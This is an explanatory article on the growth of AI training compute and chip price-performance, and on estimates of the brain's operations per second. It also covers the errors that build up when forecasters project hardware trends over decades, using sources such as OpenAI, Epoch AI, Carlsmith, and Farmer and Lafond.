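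Colossus 2 would not necessarily win on Linpack, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and engineers count H100 equivalents in the shorter number formats that AI uses. About 600,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s would equal 1.5 million H100s in 8-bit operations. But at the 64-bit speed listed for the closely related B300, their combined peak would be about 0.8 exaflop/s, below the scores of the five fastest machines on the TOP500.

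### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

Other lists record training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model. The best known is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is more than elevenfold growth per year.

OpenAI based the trend on about 15 models, choosing well-known results that had used a lot of computing for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. Where possible, its researchers counted the additions and multiplications in the model and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips typically achieved a third of their peak. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, the two methods gave 0.0054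 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 operations.) AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, was at the other end of the chart, with about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, some 300,000 times as much.

Removing DeepMind's Go programs from the list hardly changes the slope. The largest remaining run is Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, and the doubling time from AlexNet to that system is 3.5 months. But that 79 includes a roughly 32-fold adjustment for the extra data Google used in the finished product. Without the adjustment, the largest run would be a 2016 automated search for neural network designs, at 31 petaflop/s-days, and the doubling time would be about four months.

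The choice of which systems to count affects the doubling time much more. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in a June 2017 paper and took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. OpenAI listed it in an appendix of important results that needed little computing. Measured from AlexNet to the Transformer, the doubling time is about 14 months. The 3.4-month figure describes growth in the largest experiments, and some of the most influential experiments were smaller.

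OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could continue for several more years because "absolute limits remain far away": the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. At that exponential rate, however, training runs would reach those limits in only six to eight years.

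Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every four to 12 years. If the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five or six. After ten years, even if prices fell tenfold every four years, one experiment would cost about $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Yet OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told a congressional hearing in 2018 that he expected the trend to last another five years on existing types of hardware.

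The trend broke almost at once, long before money ran out. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, when the trend implied more than 500 times as much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that GPT-4, released in 2023, trained on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 130 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Training compute had therefore doubled about every nine months since 2017. The earlier pace depended on moving from a couple of graphics cards to large clusters, which researchers could do only once.

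OpenAI later added models going back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years before 2012. The figures for the added models are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but because they span half a century, that is enough to show that growth was much slower than after 2012.

### How much of the growth is spending

Epoch AI maintains the main current list. It estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5× per year, and the price-performance of AI chips 1.49× per year since 2023. These figures fit together through an identity:

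training compute = spending on chip time × peak operations per dollar × share of peak achieved

Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5× per year) by the growth in price-performance (1.49× per year) gives 5.2× per year, slightly more than the growth in training compute. Spending contributes 1.8 doublings per year and price-performance 0.6, so about three-quarters of the growth comes from bigger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow 1.49× per year and double every 21 months.

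The close match is partly luck. The product leaves out the third term, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, and the figures cover different periods. Epoch AI also measures price-performance in bit-operations, but its totals for training compute count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The margins of error are wide enough to obscure these differences. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute alone is 4× to 6×.

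"Spending on chip time" also covers both buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power developers use at one time for a leading model grows only about 2.4× per year. If the two estimates are comparable, that leaves about a factor of two for longer training runs and anything else. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, and a run as long as GPT-4's could be extended only about fourfold before reaching that limit.

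The calculation covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. It also leaves out improvements in algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, identifies algorithmic progress as the main source of recent gains in capability. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

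### Slower growth in new capacity

Developers can't train ever larger models without more chips, and growth in the supply of chips has slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× per year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5× per year since 2024. Chips hardly improved in price-performance in 2023, so nearly all of that year's growth came from higher spending. With price-performance rising 1.49× per year, spending still has to grow by about 68% per year to sustain the 2.5× growth.

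Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Five more years of 68% annual growth would take it to about $13 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy. Spending will have to slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has already slowed further, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips reach customers in quantity. However, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. It shipped 65% more chips, and the average chip was about a fifth faster.

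These are growth rates of new sales, not of the total in use. If sales keep growing 2.5× per year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate from its average of 3.3× since 2022. Training compute has been growing 5× per year, and it can outpace the total only while developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. The leading developers together probably use less than half of those chips, so they have some room to increase their share, but not much if training compute doubles relative to the total every year.

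Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that releasing a model every two years with 100 times the training compute of the last one would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. If capacity grows 2.5× per year, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

### How reliable the training lists are

Developers used to publish training compute or enough detail to calculate it. Most leading developers now keep this information secret, so many recent entries are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the same two methods that OpenAI used in 2018. They work well only if the estimator knows the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run.

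Total training compute is also less clearly defined than it was. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, from a small base. Each operation used for reasoning training also improved the model far more than one used for pretraining. A larger total therefore no longer reliably means a better model. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

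In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for its models had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said some of the models used far fewer operations. In 2025 Anthropic had corrected an outside claim, explaining that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

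One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, explained how his figure had gone wrong in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. He had worked backwards from what Anthropic charges to how large its Opus 4 models must be, and from there to their training compute. The last step uses a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of the model's weights that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor of 6 comes from the two operations per weight needed to run the model on each token, plus about four more to learn from the error. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 training tokens per active weight, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he revised this to 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives 7 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. Because he assumed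 that the training data grow in proportion to the model, any error in the model's size affects both N and D.

Errors of this kind bias the trend upward if they affect recent models more than older ones, whose developers disclosed more. If the estimates were right in 2020 but four times too high by 2026, true growth would be about 4× per year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, instead of 5×, and the doubling time would be six months instead of 5.2. The real bias is probably smaller, because the disclosure concerns only Anthropic, which believes that it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do.

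## Estimates of the brain's operations per second

Moravec, Kurzweil and Nordhaus all compared computers with a brain, so they needed an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to match or simulate one. Published estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^43, largely because researchers were answering different questions.

Simulating a brain means reproducing the activity of its parts, in whatever detail the modeller chooses, while matching its abilities only takes a program that does the same tasks by any method. The computing power needed for each can differ enormously. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in their head may need several minutes and a vast number of nerve signals, all of which a simulation would have to reproduce. A computer can get the same answer with a single operation, as Carlsmith points out. Some writers ask how many operations the brain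 itself performs, but that question may have no answer.

### Synapses times firing rate

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses that pass from cell to cell at synapses. The most common brain estimate multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

In *Brain limits* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. Bostrom, Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark published variations on this calculation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report and gave a range of estimates.

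| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Total per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

All six estimates would be wrong if a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

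The firing rate varies most, by a factor of 2,000. Recordings are a poor guide to the average because they tend to capture active neurons. The brain's energy supply is better evidence. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 per second they would use more than the whole body. He estimated the rate in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. The older rates of 10 to 200 are therefore almost certainly too high. Merkle also made an estimate from the energy needed to send a spike along a nerve fibre, and got 2 × 10^15 operations per second, a fifth of the figure from his simple count.

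### Kurzweil's change of target

Kurzweil has used several estimates of the brain's operations per second. His 1999 estimate assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said it was widely accepted that such hardware would arrive, but that the software was more controversial.

For his 2005 book, he also scaled up from parts of the brain that researchers had imitated in software. A program for locating sounds took 10^11 calculations per second and did the work of about a thousandth of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, took 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, which gives 10^15. He settled on a higher, more cautious figure of 10^16. To copy an individual's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for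 each signal at a synapse, or 10^19 per second in all.

In 2024 Kurzweil lowered his main estimate to 10^14 operations per second. By his own chart, $1,000 already bought that much computing power in 2023, the year for which he had once forecast 2 × 10^16. The lower estimate is easy to defend, since his figure of 100 trillion connections, at one spike per second each, gives exactly 10^14. But it also turned a missed forecast into a successful one, so anyone judging his record should use the same estimate throughout.

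### Carlsmith's central range

The number of operations needed to model a spike depends on how much detail the model can leave out. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. This takes one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. His upper figure of 100 operations allows for random variation, learning and effects that outlast the spike.

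A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 operations per second per neuron for a very simple rule, and up to a million for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of the currents through a neuron's membrane. With 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through brain tissue, to add little, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary.

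The range depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times per second needs 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, even at one operation per update.

The range may also understate how complicated single neurons are. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which takes about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. At that rate, a brain of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 operations per second. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

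Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. A smaller network might do as well, and the researchers were predicting the exact voltage and timing of spikes, which the brain's tasks may not require. Also, a system that takes a supercomputer to predict, such as a hurricane, can't necessarily do the supercomputer's work.

There are also reasons to think the range is too high. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe the joint activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons, so modelling every neuron may be wasteful. Carlsmith also applied the method to a computer chip, NVIDIA's V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 ticks per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

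### Simulation at different levels of detail

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, a simulation faithful enough to behave like the original brain. They did not know how much detail that would require, so they estimated the computing power needed for each level of detail and forecast when $1 million would buy it. The earlier dates assume that computing power per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend they found for supercomputers, and the later ones every 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers.

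| What the simulation represents | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
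| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

With $1 billion to spend, the dates would come 11 years earlier on the first trend and 19 years earlier on the second.

According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible levels. This was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a workshop on brain emulation.

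Two of the figures don't match the numbers used to calculate them. The figure for individual neurons is 10^18, but 10^15 synapses at 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps per second come to 10^19, as Carlsmith noticed. The figure for electrical activity is 10^22, but the roadmap assumes about 1,000 operations per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments (the small sections into which such models divide a neuron), which comes to 10^21. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 for nearly the same model, apparently by treating the operations for one millisecond as the total for a full second.

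Two early simulations offer a rough check on these estimates, although neither network behaved like a brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network with 10^11 simple neurons and 10^15 synapses. It took 27 processors, each running at 3 billion ticks per second, 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 ticks in total. That is about 30 times lower than the corrected estimate of 10^19 for individual neurons, although a processor can do more than one operation per tick. A year later, another team used an IBM supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons in more detail, with 11 billion synapses. If the computation required grows in proportion to the number of synapses, simulating a whole brain this way in real time would need between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^21 operations per second, which is close to the corrected estimate of 10^21 for electrical activity.

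Izhikevich's simulation was also limited by memory. Storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program had to regenerate the network's connections at every step.

By early 2025, $1 million in 2007 money would have bought enough RTX 5090 graphics cards at list price to perform about 8 × 10^16 32-bit operations per second. That is about 40 times what the roadmap's slower trend implied and about 1/500 of what its faster trend implied.

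### Scaling up from tasks that programs can do

Moravec's retina argument starts from a task instead of from neurons, and later writers have tried the same with other abilities. The researcher Eric Drexler used a speech recogniser that ran at 10^9 operations per second. He assumed that speech recognition occupies at least a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain would perform at most 10^12 operations per second. A similar estimate based on a translation program was 10^13.

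Carlsmith tried it with an image classifier that takes 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10. In his middle case he supposes that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons:

10^10 × 100 / (0.01 × 0.01 to 0.1) = 10^15 to 10^16

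Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He concedes that he more or less made these inputs up. Asking what share of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces may make no more sense than asking what share of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

Estimates for the retina depend heavily on what the computer must do. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and movement takes 10^9 operations per second. Neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times as many. The difference is partly because the retina does more than Moravec included, and the networks may be larger than necessary. But reproducing a tissue's signals is also much harder than doing something useful with the same image.

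### The energy limit

Physics offers an upper bound of sorts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

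20 / (3 × 10^−21) = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it discards at least eight bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could therefore do about 9 × 10^20 such operations per second.

However, nobody has shown that the brain must erase a bit for every operation a computer would need to do the same job. In principle, a machine can calculate while erasing almost nothing, if it keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain does this, because its parts waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

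A related argument uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. If every useful step takes at least one molecule, 2 × 10^20 operations per second should be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for small molecules, 10^25, is over 1,000 times the Landauer bound. The figure can exceed the bound because a computer can use many operations to calculate a chemical reaction that simply happens in a cell. For the same reason, the higher levels in their table are poor estimates of what a computer needs to match human abilities.

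### Communication between neurons

AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers move information, rather than how many operations they perform. Its measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a supercomputer benchmark that times a search through a large network of linked points. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points and each spike at a synapse as one step along a link, which gives the brain 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed roughly 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it is equivalent to about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

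The TEPS estimate is not fully independent of the synapse count, because the brain's TEPS figure is the number of spikes at synapses per second. The method counts about 600 operations per spike instead of one. The 600 reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in a few supercomputers, and that balance changes. AI chips do more arithmetic for each byte they move than older processors did, so using their ratio would raise the estimate even if nothing new had been learned about the brain.

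Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, reached a lower figure by comparing the brain with a V100. By his rough estimates, the chip moves information at least ten times as fast as the brain, which suggests that the brain needs no more than the chip's 10^14 operations per second. Comparing memory gives a higher figure. If each synapse stores one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 operations per second.

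### Whether the brain has a number of its own

Carlsmith argues that the brain has no clearly defined true speed for all these figures to measure. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Someone can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, but that number isn't a property of the steel bridge.

Even for a computer chip, the number of operations per second depends on what is counted as an operation. When an old processor runs a video game, one can correctly count the switching of its transistors, the steps of its logic circuits or the instructions of the program, and each count gives a different total. Engineers know which level of the chip they designed for arithmetic, but nobody designed the brain, where one could count the activity of ion channels, proteins, synapses or whole circuits.

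Carlsmith responds by asking only how much computing power would be enough to do everything a brain does. If some method takes 10^15 operations per second, then 10^15 is enough, whether or not the brain works that way. This question has a definite meaning, but its answer is not a minimum, because a better program might need far less. The year in which hardware reaches 10^15 is therefore not the earliest year in which machines could match people. It also isn't a forecast of when they will, because the right software may be very hard to write.

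He also considers a definition that might give the brain its own figure. It is the smallest number of operations per second that would be enough for any task a perfectly skilled programmer could make the brain do. Applied to a V100, this definition gives the right answer, 10^14. Applying it to a brain would first require deciding which interventions count as programming the brain and which count as rebuilding it.

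### How much the choice matters for dates

At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, a tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, or 5.6 years, so each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the crossing date by 5.6 years. Estimates from 10^14 to 10^25 span 11 factors of ten, which spreads the date over about 62 years.

The table starts from the RTX 5090, which offered about 5 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second per $1,000 when it launched in January 2025. The last column divides the 8-bit speed of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, by each estimate. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and can perform about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second.

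| Brain estimate | Source | $1,000 buys it in about | Colossus 2 divided by the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2024 | 2027 | 30 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, best guess | 2032 | 3 million |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of range | 2044 | 30,000 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 2049 | 3,000 |
| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 2072 | 0.3 |
| 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, small molecules | 2089 | 0.0003 |

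These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts, especially since chip prices rose in 2026. They would be further apart, spanning 164 years, if price-performance doubled only every four and a half years, as it did for inexpensive graphics cards between 2017 and 2023.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought exact numbers unnecessary because a tenfold error adds only about five years to a forecast. This reasoning is fair for any single row in their table, but it doesn't help a forecaster who can't tell which row is right. The estimates for the levels their workshop considered most plausible differ by seven orders of magnitude.

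Estimates of the computing power needed only to match human abilities vary much less. Carlsmith's central range spans a factor of 10,000, or about 23 years of growth, and the largest machines already exceed its upper end.

### What crossing the line brought

Roadrunner, the IBM supercomputer, passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, and no machine with human abilities followed. A machine running at that speed could have trained AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, in about eight minutes. That speed was available four years before AlexNet, but researchers still had to assemble the training data and find out that large neural networks worked so well.

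Later systems needed far more computing for training than for use. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to the estimate based on leaked data. A machine running at 10^15 operations per second would take more than 600 years to perform that many. A brain estimate describes the hardware needed to run a finished mind and leaves out the computing needed to produce one. Carlsmith wrote his report partly as an input to a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that does include training.

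Running a finished model is much cheaper. Suppose that a leading language model uses 450 billion weights for each token, as Nesov guessed for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. At two operations per weight, 100 tokens per second take

2 × 450 billion × 100 = 9 × 10^13 operations per second

That is far faster than anyone writes, and models of this kind now do a good deal of skilled programming and mathematics. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text and relies on an outsider's guess at the model's size, but it is some evidence that 10^15 operations per second is enough for many kinds of intellectual work. It is weaker evidence that this is enough for the other things a brain does, such as controlling a body.

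Counting memory also changes the comparison with Colossus 2. A data centre of that speed built from GB300 chips would have about 170,000 terabytes of fast memory. At one byte per synapse, that is enough for 170 to 1,700 brains, whereas comparing speeds alone gives 3 million.

Faster computers have done much less for brain emulation. The largest supercomputers have exceeded the roadmap's estimate of 10^18 operations per second for simulating spiking neurons since 2022, but a modeller also needs to know how the neurons connect and how each one behaves. Biologists mapped the connections between the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), fewer than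 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, on what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Automating that checking would do more to make the map affordable than building a faster computer to simulate the brain.

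## How uncertainty grows when a hardware trend is projected for decades

To predict when computers will match an estimate of the brain's computing power, a forecaster has to extend a hardware trend, often by decades. Such projections can be badly wrong even when the engineers who build the hardware make them, as projections of clock speed from the early 2000s were.

### The roadmap to 28.8 gigahertz

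The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what chipmakers and their suppliers would need to achieve over the next 15 years. The 2001 edition, to which more than 800 people contributed, lists the fastest processor clock as 1.7 gigahertz in 2001, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016 (Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

In March 2024 Intel announced a desktop processor that reached a record 6.2 gigahertz as sold (Intel, 2024). That is less than a quarter of the speed the roadmap projected for 2016 and below the speed it projected for 2007. Enthusiasts have pushed a single core of a similar chip to 9.2 gigahertz by cooling it with liquid nitrogen, according to PC Gamer's *Overclockers squeeze a record-topping 9.2 GHz out of a 14900KF*. Even that is short of the 10 gigahertz that Intel suggested in 2000 might be possible within about five years.

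The roadmap assumed that clock speed would double roughly every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Clock speed had been doubling every two years, which would have led to about 300 gigahertz by 2016. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, explained the slower pace by pointing out that one of the two sources of faster clocks was running out. Each manufacturing generation had made transistors about 1.4 times as fast, and engineers had gained another factor of 1.4 by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each tick of the clock. But a tick cannot be shorter than the delay of about six to eight simple logic gates, and every extra step adds some delay of its own, which limited how much further engineers could divide the work.

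Power turned out to be the tighter limit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that the power drawn by a chip had also risen exponentially, until further increases no longer made economic sense. The 2001 roadmap called for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016, but the roadmap did not list total power as a limit on clock speed until 2007. It then cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8% per year, starting from 4.7 gigahertz, which still leads to more than 9 gigahertz in 2016.

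The roadmap's figures were partly targets. Kahng listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" among the roadmap's difficulties, and red marked the requirements that nobody knew how to meet. The source note to Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* nevertheless uses the word "data" for both the measured speeds for 1976 to 1999 and the roadmap's figures for 2001 to 2016.

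### Forecast errors that accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far projections of technology costs usually miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ the average change per year and n a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each year starts where the last one ended, so a shock shifts the cost in every later year. In an ordinary trend-line model, cost always returns to the line after a shock.

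Suppose that a forecaster estimates μ from the past m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead from the latest cost. The shocks of those years add up and contribute τσ² to the variance of the forecast error. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, and repeating that mistake every year contributes τ²σ²/m. Together:

variance = σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 20, the bracket equals 10 + 5 = 15 at ten years, so the standard error is √15 · σ, or about 3.9σ. At 30 years, the bracket equals 30 + 45 = 75, and the standard error is about 8.7σ. Most of the variance comes from new shocks in forecasts of less than 20 years, and from error in the estimated rate in longer ones.

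Transistor prices, for example, fell by 39% in a typical year in Farmer and Lafond's data, with σ = 0.24 on a natural-logarithm scale. The last column accounts for the way one unusually good year tends to follow another, which makes the errors about a third larger on the logarithmic scale.

| Years ahead | Standard error | As a factor, for transistor prices | With correlated shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
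| 10 | 3.9σ | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 4.6× | 8× |
| 30 | 8.7σ | 8× | 17× |

Over 30 years, the price has roughly a one-in-three chance of ending up more than 17 times higher or lower than forecast. But transistor prices, at their usual rate, fall 17-fold in less than six years. For a technology that improves this fast, even a large error in the forecast price means only a modest error in the date when a given price is reached, provided that the trend continues.

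Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on records of 53 technologies, from industrial chemicals to solar panels and memory chips. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, once they allowed for correlated shocks. Without this, the predicted squared errors were only about half the real ones. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this well.

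The test was easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster does not know in advance which technologies will fail to improve. Only four of the remaining 53 were electronic hardware.

The model also cannot predict a lasting change in the rate. Past breaks in the data widen its margins of error, but its central forecast always continues the old trend. Extending the clock-speed trend of 1981 to 2000 to 2016 would have given a speed nearly 90 times too high. Under the model, a shortfall that large would have had about a 1 in 100 chance if clock speeds had fluctuated as much as transistor prices, and a smaller chance if they had fluctuated less. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years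 or less, because longer records of computing show acceleration.

### Twenty years of AI chips

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the price-performance of AI chips, a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years, looks fairly narrow. Over 20 years, the two ends give

2^(20/2.3) = 400-fold and 2^(20/1.4) = 20,000-fold

growth, while the central estimate of 1.7 years gives about 3,500-fold.

Even this range is too narrow, because it covers only uncertainty about the slope from 2023 to 2025 and leaves out future shocks. Farmer and Lafond's formula can include both. Epoch AI's data contain 11 changes from one quarter to the next, with an average of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.096 on a natural-logarithm scale. For a forecast of 80 quarters, the standard error is

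0.096 × √(80 + 80²/11) = 2.5

The central forecast is then about 900-fold growth, and the 90% interval runs from about tenfold to 77,000-fold. The central figure is lower than Epoch AI's because the formula estimates the growth rate from only the first and last quarters. Three years of data, in which most of the growth came from one change of chip generation, provide very little evidence about the next 20 years.

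### Physical and economic limits

Physics may rule out the upper part of that range. In 2023 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that chips using the present kind of silicon transistor could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those then on sale, with a wide margin of error. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires, along with losses from leakage. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, would allow much greater efficiency. If efficiency keeps improving 1.34× per year, as it has in leading AI supercomputers, it would reach the 200-fold ceiling in about 18 years.

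A ceiling on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become, because the cost includes electricity. NVIDIA's GB300 costs roughly $42,000 and draws about 1.4 kilowatts. Over five years, at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $4,900 worth of electricity, or 12% of its price. If the purchase price per operation falls 20,000-fold in 20 years while the energy per operation falls 200-fold, the total cost falls only about 1,800-fold, and electricity makes up more than 90% of what remains. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the ceiling hardly affects the total cost, which still falls about 370-fold.

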